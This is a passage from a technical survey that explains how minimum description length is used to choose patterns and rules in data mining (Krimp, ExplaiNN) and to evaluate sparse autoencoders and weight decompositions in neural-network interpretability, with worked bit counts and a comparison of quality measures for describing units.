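M is a set of patterns and D is the data. The first term is the number of bits needed to write out the patterns, and the second is the number needed to write out the data using them. Adding a pattern increases the first term, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the second by more. Both terms are in bits, so they can be compared directly. INSIDE-GNN also weighs information against length, but someone has to choose its penalty of 0.6 per unit.

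Galbrun stresses that compression is only a tool for comparing sets of patterns, so it is enough to calculate the code lengths, which can include fractions of a bit, without actually encoding the data. The description must still be lossless, because otherwise a set of patterns could score well by leaving out part of the data.

### Krimp

*KRIMP* (Vreeken, van Leeuwen and Siebes, 2010) applied the minimum description length (MDL) principle to itemsets. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) credits Krimp as the first data mining method to use MDL for all of its model selection.

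Krimp describes the data with a code table, a list of itemsets that each have a code. The table includes each individual item, so Krimp can encode any record. To encode a record, Krimp goes through the table from the longest itemset to the shortest and uses each one whose items are all in the record and not yet covered. An itemset that accounts for a share p of all uses has a code of −log₂ p bits, so the most used itemsets have the shortest codes.

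The search is greedy. It starts with single items and tries the frequent itemsets one by one, beginning with the most frequent. It keeps an itemset if the total description gets shorter and otherwise discards it for good. An optional pruning step removes itemsets that later additions have made useless. On the loan table, the search gives these lengths:

| Itemsets in the code table | Code table | Six applicants | Total |
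|---|---|---|---|
| Single units only | 16 bits | 26 bits | 42 bits |
| Single units and {A, B} | 18 bits | 19 bits | 37 bits |
| Single units, {A, B} and {A, B, D} | 28 bits | 17 bits | 45 bits |

Krimp keeps only {A, B} of the four itemsets that have more than one unit and a support of at least 2. It rejects {A, B, D} because adding it saves two bits on the applicants but adds ten to the table. It also rejects {A, D} and {B, D}, because {A, B} already covers part of every record in which they occur.

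The reduction is far larger on real data. In a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, 5.5 billion itemsets occur at least once. Krimp chose 442 of them in under four hours, and encoding the data with these took about a fifth of the bits needed with single items. Vreeken and colleagues also used Krimp as a classifier. They built a code table for each class and assigned each new record to the class whose table encoded it in the fewest bits. Over 19 datasets, this method was right 84.5% of the time on average, the same as a support vector machine, a standard classifier. The chosen itemsets therefore capture much of what distinguishes the classes, even though Krimp does not look for differences between them.

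A set of patterns selected by compression is one good summary among several. Vreeken and colleagues ran Krimp again on five datasets after banning every itemset it had chosen the first time. The new sets compressed the data almost as well, with a loss of at most 0.6 percentage points. A pattern missing from the chosen set may therefore still occur in the data.

Krimp also needs a list of all frequent itemsets before it can start, so it returns fewer patterns but still requires mining the full set. Slim, a successor by Smets and Vreeken, builds its patterns directly from the data by joining patterns that occur together. It considers far fewer candidates than Krimp and often compresses better.

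### Rules between layers

An itemset of units shows which units are active together but not how one layer relates to another. In *What's in the Box?*, Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021) therefore looked for rules X → Y, where X is a set of units in one layer and Y is a set of units in another. Their method, ExplaiNN, extends GRAB, which Fischer and Vreeken designed in 2019 to find small sets of rules in any table of yes/no data.

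ExplaiNN runs inputs through a trained network and records which units are active on each, with zero as the threshold for ReLU units. It then searches for rules between two layers at a time. Fischer and colleagues start at the output and work backwards. In the first round, X is a set of class labels and Y is a set of units in the last hidden layer. In the next round, these units become the X of new rules, whose Y is one layer further back. Chains of such rules link a label to units near the input.

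The rules therefore point in the opposite direction to the computation. A rule from "husky" to five units means these units are usually active on pictures of huskies. It does not mean the network answers "husky" whenever they are active, since the same units may be active on many other pictures.

### The code length of a rule

Without any rules, ExplaiNN describes each unit separately by specifying the inputs on which it is active. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and unit y is active on 100 of them. There are C(1000, 100) ways to choose those 100 inputs, so identifying the right choice takes log₂ C(1000, 100), or about 464 bits.

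Now suppose that unit x, in another layer, is also active on 100 inputs, and that x and y are both active on 95. If the description already contains the inputs on which x is active, the rule x → y makes the description of y much shorter. It only has to state which 95 of x's 100 inputs also activate y, and which 5 of the 1,000 inputs activate y without x.

The description also has to include the rule itself. Its cost is

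L(X → Y) = L_N(|X|) + L_N(|Y|) + L(X) + L(Y) + L_pc(|T_X|)

The first two terms encode the number of units on each side, using a code for whole numbers that takes 1.5 bits for 1 and 2.5 bits for 2. L(X) and L(Y) encode which units these are, with shorter codes for units that are active more often. T_X is the set of inputs to which the rule applies, and the last term encodes how many of these inputs the rule holds for. For 100 inputs, the last term is 3.7 bits, according to the worked example in the paper's supplement, *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*.

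If the two layers have 8,192 units in total and all are active equally often, naming a unit takes 13 bits. The rule then takes 3 + 26 + 4 = 33 bits.

| Part of the description | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which 100 of all 1,000 inputs activate y | 464 bits | |
| Which 95 of x's 100 inputs activate y | | 26 bits |
| Which 5 of all 1,000 inputs activate y without x | | 43 bits |
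| The rule x → y | | 33 bits |
| Total | 464 bits | 102 bits |

The rule saves 362 bits, so ExplaiNN would accept it.

The same calculation replaces the minimum support. If x and y were each active on the same two inputs and nowhere else, the rule would have a confidence of 100%, but describing y without the rule would take only 19 bits, fewer than the rule itself takes. A rule also can't shorten the description if its confidence only reflects how common a unit is, as with D → A in the loan table.

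MDL also favours combining rules. Suppose a third unit, z, is active on the same 95 of x's inputs as y, and on five others. With separate rules for y and z, the description identifies those 95 inputs twice. The single rule x → {y, z} identifies them once and names x once, which saves about 45 bits. It also shows that y and z are active together whenever the rule holds, which two separate rules would not.

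The rules must not be circular, because nobody could reconstruct x or y if each helped to describe the other.

### "At least k of these units"

Activations are noisy, and a rule that requires every unit to be active fails when even one is inactive. Suppose five units are each independently active on 90% of the pictures of a class. All five are active on only 59% of these pictures, but at least four are active on 92%.

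ExplaiNN therefore allows conditions of the form "at least k of these units" on both sides of a rule. This is the M-of-N form that Towell and Shavlik extracted from weights and TREPAN used in its decision trees. ExplaiNN tries each possible k and keeps the one that gives the shortest description. A low k makes a rule hold more often, but it does not automatically shorten the description, because corrections for the inactive units also take up bits.

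With k = 1, the condition means "at least one of these". Class labels need this option because each picture has only one label, so a rule that required both "pug" and "Pekinese" would never apply. A rule that requires at least one of several breeds can describe units that those breeds share. GRAB had no such option, and this was a main reason for developing ExplaiNN.

### The search

Two layers of 20 units each allow more than a trillion rules, and any subset of these rules is a possible answer. Apriori's shortcut does not help, because the value of a rule depends on which other rules are already in the set. ExplaiNN uses a greedy search in two stages.

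1. **Add rules with one unit on the right.** For each unit y, list the units x in the other layer for which x → y has a confidence above a threshold θ, and sort them by confidence. Try the first unit on the list as the left side of a rule, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, each with every possible k. Add the best of these rules if it shortens the description.
2. **Merge rules.** Take pairs of rules whose left sides differ by at most μ units. Combine their right sides, and try both the union and the intersection of their left sides. Accept a merger if it shortens the description, and repeat until no merger does.

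The method does not guarantee the best set. In particular, it can miss combinations, because stage 1 evaluates each x separately before combining them. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is active on half of the inputs, and y is active exactly when both are. The rule {x₁, x₂} → y has a confidence of 100%, but x₁ → y and x₂ → y each have a confidence of only 50%. With a threshold of 60%, neither unit would be on the list.

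Fischer and colleagues call ExplaiNN "non-parametric" although users have to set θ and μ. They treat both as ways to save time, since the description is shortest when nothing is excluded, and to let users leave out rules that do not interest them.

In the worst case, the running time grows steeply with the size of the layers. Fischer's doctoral thesis, *more than the sum of its parts* (2022), which includes a revised version of the paper, gives a bound for merging that rises with the fourth power of the number of units on the right-hand side. Doubling that layer could multiply the time by 16. In the experiments, ExplaiNN took minutes on small networks and up to six hours on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It returned between a few hundred and 3,000 rules, far fewer than the millions that ordinary rule mining can produce but still more than most people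 would read.

### Recovering planted rules

Nobody knows the correct set of rules for a real network, so Fischer and colleagues first tested the search on artificial tables with 10,000 rows. They planted between 10 and 500 rules with up to five items on each side. Each rule applied to 2% to 8% of the rows and had a confidence between 50% and 100%. They then flipped 0.1% of all entries at random and added five columns of pure noise. ExplaiNN found most of the planted rules exactly and returned no redundant ones.

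In a second series with 100 planted rules, they raised the share of flipped entries in steps to 10%, where the table contained more noise than signal. They report that the method still worked with almost as much noise as signal.

These tests show that the search can find rules of this form where they exist, but they cannot show that a real network's activations consist of such rules.

### Filters for handwritten digits

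The first real network was a small convolutional network that classified handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image, which gives one unit per filter and position. Fischer and colleagues mined rules with digit labels (0 to 9) on the left side and units of individual filters on the right. Because each unit has a position, they could draw the right side of a rule as a group of pixels.

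One filter in the second layer detected horizontal edges. A single group of its units corresponded to the top stroke that 0, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 share. In the first layer, some rules for another filter covered strokes shared by several digits, such as the one at the top left of 4 and 9. A third filter was active around the digits instead of on them, like a stencil.

Fischer and colleagues compared the rules with two common ways of examining a filter. The average activation for each digit mostly showed the digit itself. A prototype, an artificial image designed to activate chosen units strongly, looked like a maze. Neither method shows which digits to consider together, whereas ExplaiNN selects the groups of labels as part of its search. They made the comparison by eye and did not measure how well people understood the filters.

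### Groups of units in image classifiers

The main experiments used VGG-S and GoogLeNet, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. A rule in VGG-S linked seven small dog breeds, including the pug, the Pekinese and the Shih-Tzu, to five units in the last hidden layer. A prototype for all five units together resembled the typical face of these breeds, while prototypes for the individual units showed little that was recognisable.

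Other rules separated similar classes. Siberian huskies and malamutes look much alike, and ExplaiNN found three groups of units for them:

| Label | What the prototype seemed to show |
|---|---|
| Husky or malamute | Black-and-white fur, shared shape of head and ears |
| Husky only | Sharper head, more pointed ears |
| Malamute only | Fluffier fur |

Rules can also divide a class. Three rules for Great Danes had prototypes with different coat colours and patterns, while a prototype for the whole class was hard to interpret. Some rules joined classes that people would not group together, such as the jackfruit and the squirrel monkey, whose head has a similar shape and texture when seen from above.

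Chains of rules showed how parts might combine. For totem poles, groups of units in the last two hidden layers had prototypes resembling carved animals. The chain continued to filters in the last convolutional layer, where some responded to vertical shapes in the middle of the image and others to roof-like shapes at the top. A chain for several dog breeds led to side views of animals, with legs at the bottom of the image. Fischer and colleagues consider this a sign of overfitting, since many of the training photographs show these dogs from the side.

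In GoogLeNet, ExplaiNN found similar groups, such as units shared by four curly-haired breeds. The prototypes were harder to read, which Fischer and colleagues attribute to the drawing method.

The prototypes are suggestive, but the thesis acknowledges that they leave viewers "room for interpretation". Another weakness of the dog-face comparison is that it involves different numbers of units. Fischer and colleagues observed that prototypes generally became sharper when they involved more units, so an image for any five units may look clearer than an image for one. Prototypes for five randomly chosen units would show how much of the clarity comes from the rule.

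### Cutting the weights

Fischer and colleagues also tested the rules without relying on visual judgment. For each class in VGG-S, they found the units that any rule linked to that class and set the weights from those units to the class's output to zero. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen weights to the same output. For every class, removing the rule-linked weights reduced accuracy much further, in most cases to zero.

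The network then often predicted a closely related class. It labelled fire salamanders as spotted salamanders, barbells as dumbbells and palaces as monasteries. This helps to interpret the zeros, because the network can misclassify every picture of a class while still computing some information about that class. The class's score only has to fall below that of its nearest rival.

The experiment gives good evidence that the rules find units on which the classification depends. But random weights are a weak comparison. The rules select units that are active on the class's pictures, while many random weights will come from inactive units, and cutting those has no effect on the output. Cutting weights from the units most often active for each class, found by a simple count like the one Geng and colleagues used for digits, might do as much damage as following the rules. If it did, the experiment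 would support the choice of single units but not the more interesting claim that they work in groups.

This experiment also did not test the chains of rules, because it cut only weights that lead directly to the output. Testing whether the units for totem poles in one hidden layer depend on the linked units in the previous layer would require an ablation between those layers.

### What fine-tuning changed

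The last experiment compared the original VGG-S, trained on ImageNet, with a fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning means further training on a new task, here recognising 102 kinds of flower from a set of about 8,000 images. Fischer and colleagues mined the fine-tuned network for rules from flower labels to units in its last hidden layer. They then drew prototypes for the same groups of units in both versions.

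The two sets of images were almost identical. Those from the original network had less intense colours but still showed the flowers' shapes and patterns, even though that network had never been trained to tell these flowers apart. Some prototypes in both sets also contained eyes or beaks. Fischer and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had mostly rerouted existing information to new labels and taught the network few new features.

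The supplement calls the similarity "a strong indication" that the information was already there, while the thesis writes that it "might be an indication". The thesis's more cautious wording seems right. As the supplement explains, fine-tuning often leaves the earlier layers fixed and trains only the last ones for a short time. If that happened here, the hidden units would look the same before and after fine-tuning because hardly anything could change them. The result would still show that the old features were good enough for the new task, but not that the network would have reused them if its earlier layers had been free to change.

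### Limits of the method

Like INSIDE-GNN, ExplaiNN discards the strength of activations, as Fischer and colleagues acknowledge. But compression does not require yes/no data. RealKrimp extends Krimp to numbers by using a range of values for each attribute in a pattern, and *Mint* (2020) also uses MDL to search for numerical patterns. In activation data, such a pattern might be "unit 3 between 0.5 and 1 and unit 8 above 2".

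The rules also record only activity, not its absence. Fischer's thesis points out that networks, like people, use missing features, and proposes adding negation. In the loan network, unit B is active only if there are no debts, so a rule would need negation to express that condition.

A more basic limit is that a rule records co-activation, not cause. Units in two layers can be active on the same inputs without any connection between them, as with unit D and loan approval. The code length cannot be used to distinguish such a case from a real connection, because it depends only on the table of activations and not on the weights.

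The choice of code also matters. Galbrun notes that researchers who design a code by hand risk being accused of "putting your fingers on the scale". ExplaiNN's code has such a bias against units that are active most of the time. Suppose y is active on 900 of 1,000 inputs, including all 300 on which x is active. Describing y alone takes 464 bits. A rule predicting y from x accounts for 300 of the 900 cases, but the code specifies the other 600 as 600 out of all 1,000 inputs, which takes 966 bits. ExplaiNN would therefore reject the rule, even though its confidence is 100%. A code that left out the 300 inputs already dealt with would need only 410 bits, and the 54 bits saved would be more than enough to describe the rule. The bias does little harm where most units are inactive on most inputs, but elsewhere it could cause ExplaiNN to miss real rules.

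The experiments used only convolutional image classifiers. Images suit the method because one can draw a prototype for any group of units, and no equally simple picture shows what a group of units in a language model represents. Fischer and colleagues left language models to future work, along with scaling from thousands of units to entire networks. The 4,096 activations of a single layer in LLaMA-3 8B are within the size they report, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with millions of features is too large, at least without a faster search.

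### Work since 2021

Fischer's thesis combined pattern mining and neural networks in two other ways. One method searches for combinations of words that distinguish the texts a language model misclassifies from those it classifies correctly. It mines the model's inputs rather than its activations.

The other reverses the roles and uses a neural network to mine patterns. It is an autoencoder with yes/no values, trained so that each hidden unit stands for one itemset. Because training adjusts all patterns gradually, the method does not have to list candidate patterns. It handled several hundred thousand genetic variants, whereas Fischer says earlier methods could handle at most a few thousand columns. Like an SAE, it learns a dictionary of patterns by reconstructing its input. Fischer suggested extending it to richer patterns and using it to explore large modern networks.

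The thesis also proposed mining the activations of transformers and graph neural networks, which would probably require new kinds of pattern for sequences and graphs. INSIDE-GNN now covers graph networks. For language models, the closest work uses other methods, such as Clarke's groups of co-occurring SAE features and the neural chunks of Wu and colleagues. Some mechanistic interpretability researchers have also begun to judge SAEs by description length. The project page of Fischer and colleagues offers the ExplaiNN source code from June 2021 and lists only the original paper as a related publication.

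## Description length in sparse autoencoders and weight decomposition

ExplaiNN uses the minimum description length (MDL) principle to describe a network's activations. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp had already applied it to a network's weights in 1993. They minimised the total number of bits needed to state the weights and to correct the network's errors on the training examples. A weight takes more bits when it has to be stated more precisely. For example, a number between 0 and 1 takes 3 bits to the nearest eighth and 10 bits to about the nearest thousandth. Hinton and van Camp therefore added random noise to the weights and let training adjust the amount. If the network works despite a lot of noise in a weight, a rough value is enough, and it takes few bits. They wanted to prevent overfitting when training examples are scarce, not to make the network readable.

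Mechanistic interpretability (MI) researchers turned to MDL three decades later, because of a problem with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### Feature splitting and absorption

SAE training favours reconstructions that use few active features. A larger dictionary makes this easier through feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a broad one and only the best match has to be active. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, mention dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Splitting sometimes reveals a real distinction, but the pressure for sparsity encourages it even when it doesn't. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one entry for every activation in the data, so only one feature is active at a time, but the SAE has memorised the data without finding any structure.

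A general feature can also fail to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature covers them. Suppose an SAE has one feature for animals and one for birds. Both should be active on a text about a sparrow, but the SAE can use one fewer active feature by adding the animal direction to the bird feature and leaving the animal feature off. MI researchers call this absorption. It is easy to overlook because the animal feature still responds only to animals, even though it misses some of them.

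### The bits in an SAE's code

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing between SAEs by description length instead of sparsity. They imagine sending a model's activations to another person. For each token, the sender states which features are active and how strongly, and the receiver rebuilds the activations with the SAE's decoder. If L₀ of the D features in the dictionary are active, this takes at most about

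L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

where B is the number of bits for each feature's strength and log₂ D is the number needed to name the feature. A larger dictionary usually lowers L₀ but makes each name longer, so beyond some size the total starts to rise. The comparison is between SAEs that reconstruct the activations equally well.

To illustrate the trade-off, Ayonrinde and colleagues calculated three code lengths for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 7 bits per number.

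| Code | Published bits per token |
|---|---|
| An existing SAE with 25,000 features, 65 of them active | 1,405 |
| The layer's 768 activations | 5,376 |
| One dictionary entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 13,993 |

The last figure appears to be an error. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, naming one of these texts takes 1,999 bits. The formula adds 7 bits for the strength, which gives 2,006 bits, but the published figure is 7 times 1,999. With this corrected, the SAE still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin.

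The SAE also reproduces only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes are treated as exact. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison "slightly unfair" for this reason, but the difference in accuracy could explain most of the gap in description length between the SAE and the raw activations. By a standard result in information theory, an ideal code for the raw activations needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.9 bits per number, to reach the same accuracy, which is about 1,470 bits per token. The SAE's 1,405 bits are also an upper bound, so these figures don't show which code is shorter.

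None of the three figures includes the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues include it in their definition of description length but treat its size as negligible because it is sent only once. This is reasonable for an ordinary SAE. At 7 bits per number, 25,000 features with 768 numbers each take 134 million bits, or 0.13 bits per token when spread over a billion tokens. But a dictionary that memorises the data grows with the data. If it had one entry for each of a billion tokens, identifying an entry would take only 30 bits, so this useless dictionary would easily give the shortest description unless its entries were also counted, which would add 5,376 bits per token.

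### When a split shortens the code

Stating whether a feature is active on each input takes an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

per input if the feature is active on a share p of inputs. Ayonrinde and colleagues use this to work out when splitting is worthwhile. Suppose A and B are two properties of the input. An SAE can have one feature for each, and activate both when both properties are present. Or it can add a third feature for the combination, so that at most one feature is active at a time. The third feature always makes the code sparser, but it doesn't always make it shorter. In this example, A and B are each present in 10% of inputs:

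| A and B both present | Features | Average number active | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs, as chance predicts | A; B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% of inputs, as chance predicts | A alone; B alone; both | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs | A; B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% of inputs | A alone; B alone; both | 0.12 | 0.69 |

A separate feature for the combination is justified only when A and B occur together often enough. Krimp uses a very similar test to decide whether to add the itemset {A, B} to its code table, but it also counts the bits for the new entry.

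Absorption is harder to prevent this way. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and 2% mention a bird. If the animal feature is active for birds too, the two features take H(0.10) + H(0.02) = 0.61 bits. If the bird feature absorbs it, so that the animal feature is active only for other animals, they take H(0.08) + H(0.02) = 0.54 bits. With an ordinary SAE, minimising description length therefore favours absorption, just as sparsity does.

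Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a hierarchical code for such cases. It first encodes whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. The animal feature then stays complete, and the code is always shorter than the one with absorption. But for features this rare, the saving is less than 1% (0.541 bits against 0.544), so even with the right architecture, minimizing description length only weakly discourages absorption.

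### The best dictionary for handwritten digits

A short code can be unreadable, as compressed files show. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, meaning that a person should be able to understand each feature separately and combine the explanations. Ordinary SAEs meet this condition formally because their decoder adds up the active features' directions.

They tested the approach on images of handwritten digits, training SAEs of different widths to the same reconstruction error and rounding the feature strengths to about 5 bits. Narrow SAEs with many active features learned small fragments and dots. Very wide SAEs with few active features learned shapes close to whole digits from the training set. The shortest code came from an SAE between these extremes, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

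This is the hoped-for result, but the evidence comes from only one simple dataset and a visual judgment of the features. Ayonrinde and colleagues did not search for the best dictionary size on GPT-2. That search would take a lot of compute, because their method requires training many SAEs and then comparing them. They suggest adding the code length to the training loss instead.

### Splitting the weights into parts

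An SAE's features might not be the ones the network uses, since the SAE can add any feature that helps it reconstruct the activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) decompose the weights instead. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all the network's weights as one long list of numbers and writes that list as a sum of parts, each a list of the same length. A part can therefore involve many units and several layers.

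The method assumes that a network needs only some of its weights for any one input. In the loan network, units A and B are inactive for applicant 6, who has debts and nothing else. Setting all the weights into these units to zero leaves the output for this applicant unchanged.

Braun and colleagues want the parts to add up to the original weights, as few parts as possible to be necessary for each input, and each part to be simple. They measure simplicity by rank. A part of rank one responds to a single direction in the activations and writes a single direction in return, and more complicated parts have a higher rank. With C parts in total, the description length for an input x is

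L(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α × rank)

where the sum covers the parts that x requires. The first term names a part and the second charges for its complexity.

Suppose there are 1,024 parts, so naming one takes 10 bits, and each unit of rank adds α bits. Two rank-one parts that the network always uses together take 20 + 2α bits, while a single rank-two part takes 10 + 2α, so merging them gives a shorter description. But if the network often uses one without the other, the merged part needs α extra bits each time only one is used. The researcher chooses α. If it is zero, everything merges back into the original network, and if it is very large, every part has rank one.

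Neither the number of parts nor their rank changes smoothly, so APD trains with substitutes for both. It uses gradients to estimate each part's influence on the output, keeps only the most influential parts, and trains these to reproduce the output. It replaces rank with a penalty on the parts' weight matrices.

### Results in toy models

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks for which they had a good idea of the correct parts.

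| Toy model | Parts APD should find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition: 5 features in 2 dimensions, or 40 in 10 | One per feature | Directions almost exact, but weights about 11% and 7% too small |
| 100 functions computed by 50 units | One per function | A part for every function, though some also contained a little of a second one |
| 100 functions computed by two layers of 25 units | One per function, across both layers | Similar, with more parts that mixed two functions |

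Standard matrix factorisation could not have solved the first task, because it finds at most as many parts as there are dimensions. In the second model, Braun and colleagues also found direct causal evidence for the decomposition by removing half of the parts at a time. The output hardly changed as long as the parts for the active inputs remained, but the error rose sharply when any of those parts were removed.

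APD was impractical for real models because each part needed about as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on the training settings.

### From toy models to a language model

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computing resources needed by using only rank-one parts, each within a single weight matrix. Its method, SPD, also trains a second network to predict which parts each input requires. SPD does not shrink the weights as APD does, and it is less sensitive to hyperparameters. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) then applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 small.

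In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, except for the matrices that translate between tokens and activations. Their method, VPD, used about 10,000 of the 38,912 parts available, and each token required 205 on average. Many parts had a recognisable role, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but". Others worked across several attention heads, and removing one of these reduced attention to recent tokens in more than one head.

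The main change in VPD addresses a loophole in which a decomposition has a separate part for every input, plus a remainder that makes the parts add up to the original weights. Each input would then require only one part, and the decomposition would meet Braun and colleagues' definition of "faithfulness", which concerns only this sum. Yet none of the parts would have anything to do with how the network works.

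To rule this out, the output must stay the same when one removes any combination of the unnecessary parts, each fully or partly. Invented parts fail this test because the ones left in place change the output. SPD tries random combinations, while VPD also searches for the combination that changes the output most.

The same requirement discourages feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with between half and four times the usual number of parts, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. In addition, 57% of the features in a small transcoder had several close matches in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's parts. This comparison is less convincing because VPD's parts vary more between training runs, so they have fewer close matches anyway.

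The decomposition is still far from exact. With only the parts that VPD marks as necessary, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts also ruins the output. A 20-step search for such a combination produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions, and a 320-step search produced one of 40. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring full robustness would be too strict, because in superposition unused parts add a little noise that normally cancels out, and a search can remove just the noise that pushes in one direction. They do not know how much robustness is enough.

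### Itemsets of parts

Since VPD's parts each belong to one weight matrix, Bushnaq and colleagues also group parts that work together across matrices. They record which parts each token requires, round the values to yes or no, and count how often each pair occurs together. This is a table of items and records, and the counts are the supports of pairs. They then look for the grouping that minimises

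Σ s × (log₂ k + α × rank)

where k is the number of groups and s is the number of tokens that require a given group. For two equally common rank-one parts, merging shortens the description if

α < c/(1 − c) × ½ log₂ k

where c is the share of one part's tokens that also require the other. With 10,000 groups and α = 10, for example, c has to be just over 60%.

A group counts as necessary if at least one of its members is necessary, so it is more like ExplaiNN's "at least one of these" conditions than an ordinary itemset. Bushnaq and colleagues seldom used the groups because they found most single parts readable enough. They also did not tune α carefully.

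### The codes compared

| Method | What it encodes | Lossless? | Counts the dictionary? | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krimp | Yes/no records | Yes | Yes | Tests candidate itemsets one by one |
| ExplaiNN | Yes/no activations | Yes | Yes, as the cost of each rule | Adds and merges rules greedily |
| MDL selection of SAEs | Real-valued activations | No, but the error is fixed | In the definition, not in the calculations | Trains several SAEs and compares them |
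| APD | The weights each input requires | No, outputs match approximately | No, but rank counts at every use | Gradient descent |
| VPD's grouping step | Yes/no table of required parts | No, a group doesn't show which members were necessary | No | Merges pairs, choosing at random among the best |

Ayonrinde and colleagues hold the error constant for SAEs, which answers Galbrun's objection to lossy codes, but their GPT-2 figures compare codes of different accuracy. ExplaiNN's code is lossless only for the yes/no table, not for the activations.

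Counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary makes more difference. It stops Krimp from adding {A, B, D} to the code table for the loan network. A method that doesn't count these bits needs another way to limit the dictionary's size. For SAEs, the bits needed to name each active feature limit it only weakly, since doubling the dictionary adds just one bit per active feature. VPD instead relies on its removal test, which seems to work better because it depends on how the network behaves.

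Pattern miners add patterns one at a time, so they can state how many bits each one saves. Gradient descent can handle much larger problems because it adjusts millions of numbers at once, but it minimises only an approximation of the code length. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that a short description of the weights in use need not be a short description of the computation, and that nobody has a general measure of how simple a computation is.

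### Where the idea came from

Both fields use the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite Peter Grünwald's 2007 textbook on MDL and a 2012 paper by Ramirez and Sapiro that applies the principle to dictionary learning, but no work on pattern mining. The paper by Braun and colleagues cites Ayonrinde and colleagues. Like the 2026 VPD paper, it does not cite Rissanen, Grünwald, Hinton and van Camp, or Krimp. Lee Sharkey co-wrote all these MI papers except the one by Christensen and Riggs, so the idea seems to have spread mainly within one small group.

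Pattern mining and this work on neural networks took the description length principle from a common source. SAEs also descend from decades of research on sparse coding, according to Barez and colleagues. Some of the details look reinvented rather than inherited. VPD penalises parts that many tokens require because, Bushnaq and colleagues argue, an error in such parts affects more outputs, so their weights need to be more precise. Hinton and van Camp had earlier penalised the precision of weights too. The grouping step is even closer to pattern mining, since it joins parts much as Slim joins itemsets, although Slim also counts the bits needed to describe the patterns themselves.

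## Describing what a unit responds to

Description length can help researchers choose a dictionary of features or a set of rules, but it does not show what any one feature or unit responds to. To find that out, they look for a readable description of the inputs that activate it. The data form a table with one row per input. One column records whether the unit is active, and the others record properties people can name. A good description uses these properties to pick out the rows where the unit is active and few others.

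### Subgroup discovery

Data miners have worked on subgroup discovery, a more general form of this task, since the 1990s. They search for groups of records that have a short description and in which some target property is unusually common or rare. Wrobel's *An Algorithm for Multi-relational Discovery of Subgroups* gives the example that patients who were once treated in a small hospital may suffer complications more often than other patients. *Experiences with Knowledge Discovery Paradigms* (Klösgen, 1999) divides the design of Explora, an early subgroup discovery program, into patterns, search and the evaluation of interestingness. The same approach can describe a unit, with images as the records and the unit's activity as the target.

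A large group with a slightly raised share of the target and a small group with a very high share can both be interesting, so a quality measure has to weigh size against deviation. Wrobel multiplies the two:

quality = (share of all records in the group) × (share of the target in the group − share of the target overall)

Weighted relative accuracy (WRAcc) is a standard measure in pattern mining. Researchers who describe units in image networks usually use intersection over union (IoU) instead, also known as the Jaccard index. They divide the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the unit by the number that fit the description, activate the unit, or do both.

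The measures can disagree. Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 1,000 images, and two concepts are candidates for its description.

| | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the concept | 200 | 40 |
| Of these, images that activate the unit | 80 | 38 |
| Share of the concept's images that activate the unit | 40% | 95% |
| Share of the unit's 100 images that have the concept | 80% | 38% |
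| IoU | 80/220 = 0.36 | 38/102 = **0.37** |
| WRAcc | 0.20 × (0.40 − 0.10) = **0.060** | 0.04 × (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.034 |

Concept A has 42 more active images than B and 118 more inactive ones. Under WRAcc, each active image adds 0.0009 to the score and each inactive one subtracts 0.0001, so one extra active image offsets nine inactive ones. IoU is stricter, because broadening a description raises it only if the ratio of added active images to added inactive ones exceeds the current IoU. Here that ratio is 42/118 = 0.36, just below B's IoU of 0.37.

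The gap widens for units that are active less often. If a unit is active on 0.5% of inputs, one active input offsets 199 inactive ones under WRAcc, while IoU does not depend on the overall share of active inputs. WRAcc therefore suits a search for anything unusual, and IoU suits a search for a label that fits the unit and little else. But even the label with the higher IoU here misses 62 of the unit's 100 images, so both percentages in the table are worth reporting alongside any single score.

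Both measures are used in more than one field. *Anytime Discovery of a Diverse Set of Patterns with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2016) lists the Jaccard coefficient among the measures already in use for subgroup discovery. Atzmueller, in *Subgroup Discovery*, describes a family of measures that raise the group's size to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying. A power of 1 gives the same ranking as WRAcc, while a power of 0.5 would rank B above A. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues used WRAcc to describe the graph nodes on which INSIDE-GNN's rules hold.

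### Redescription mining

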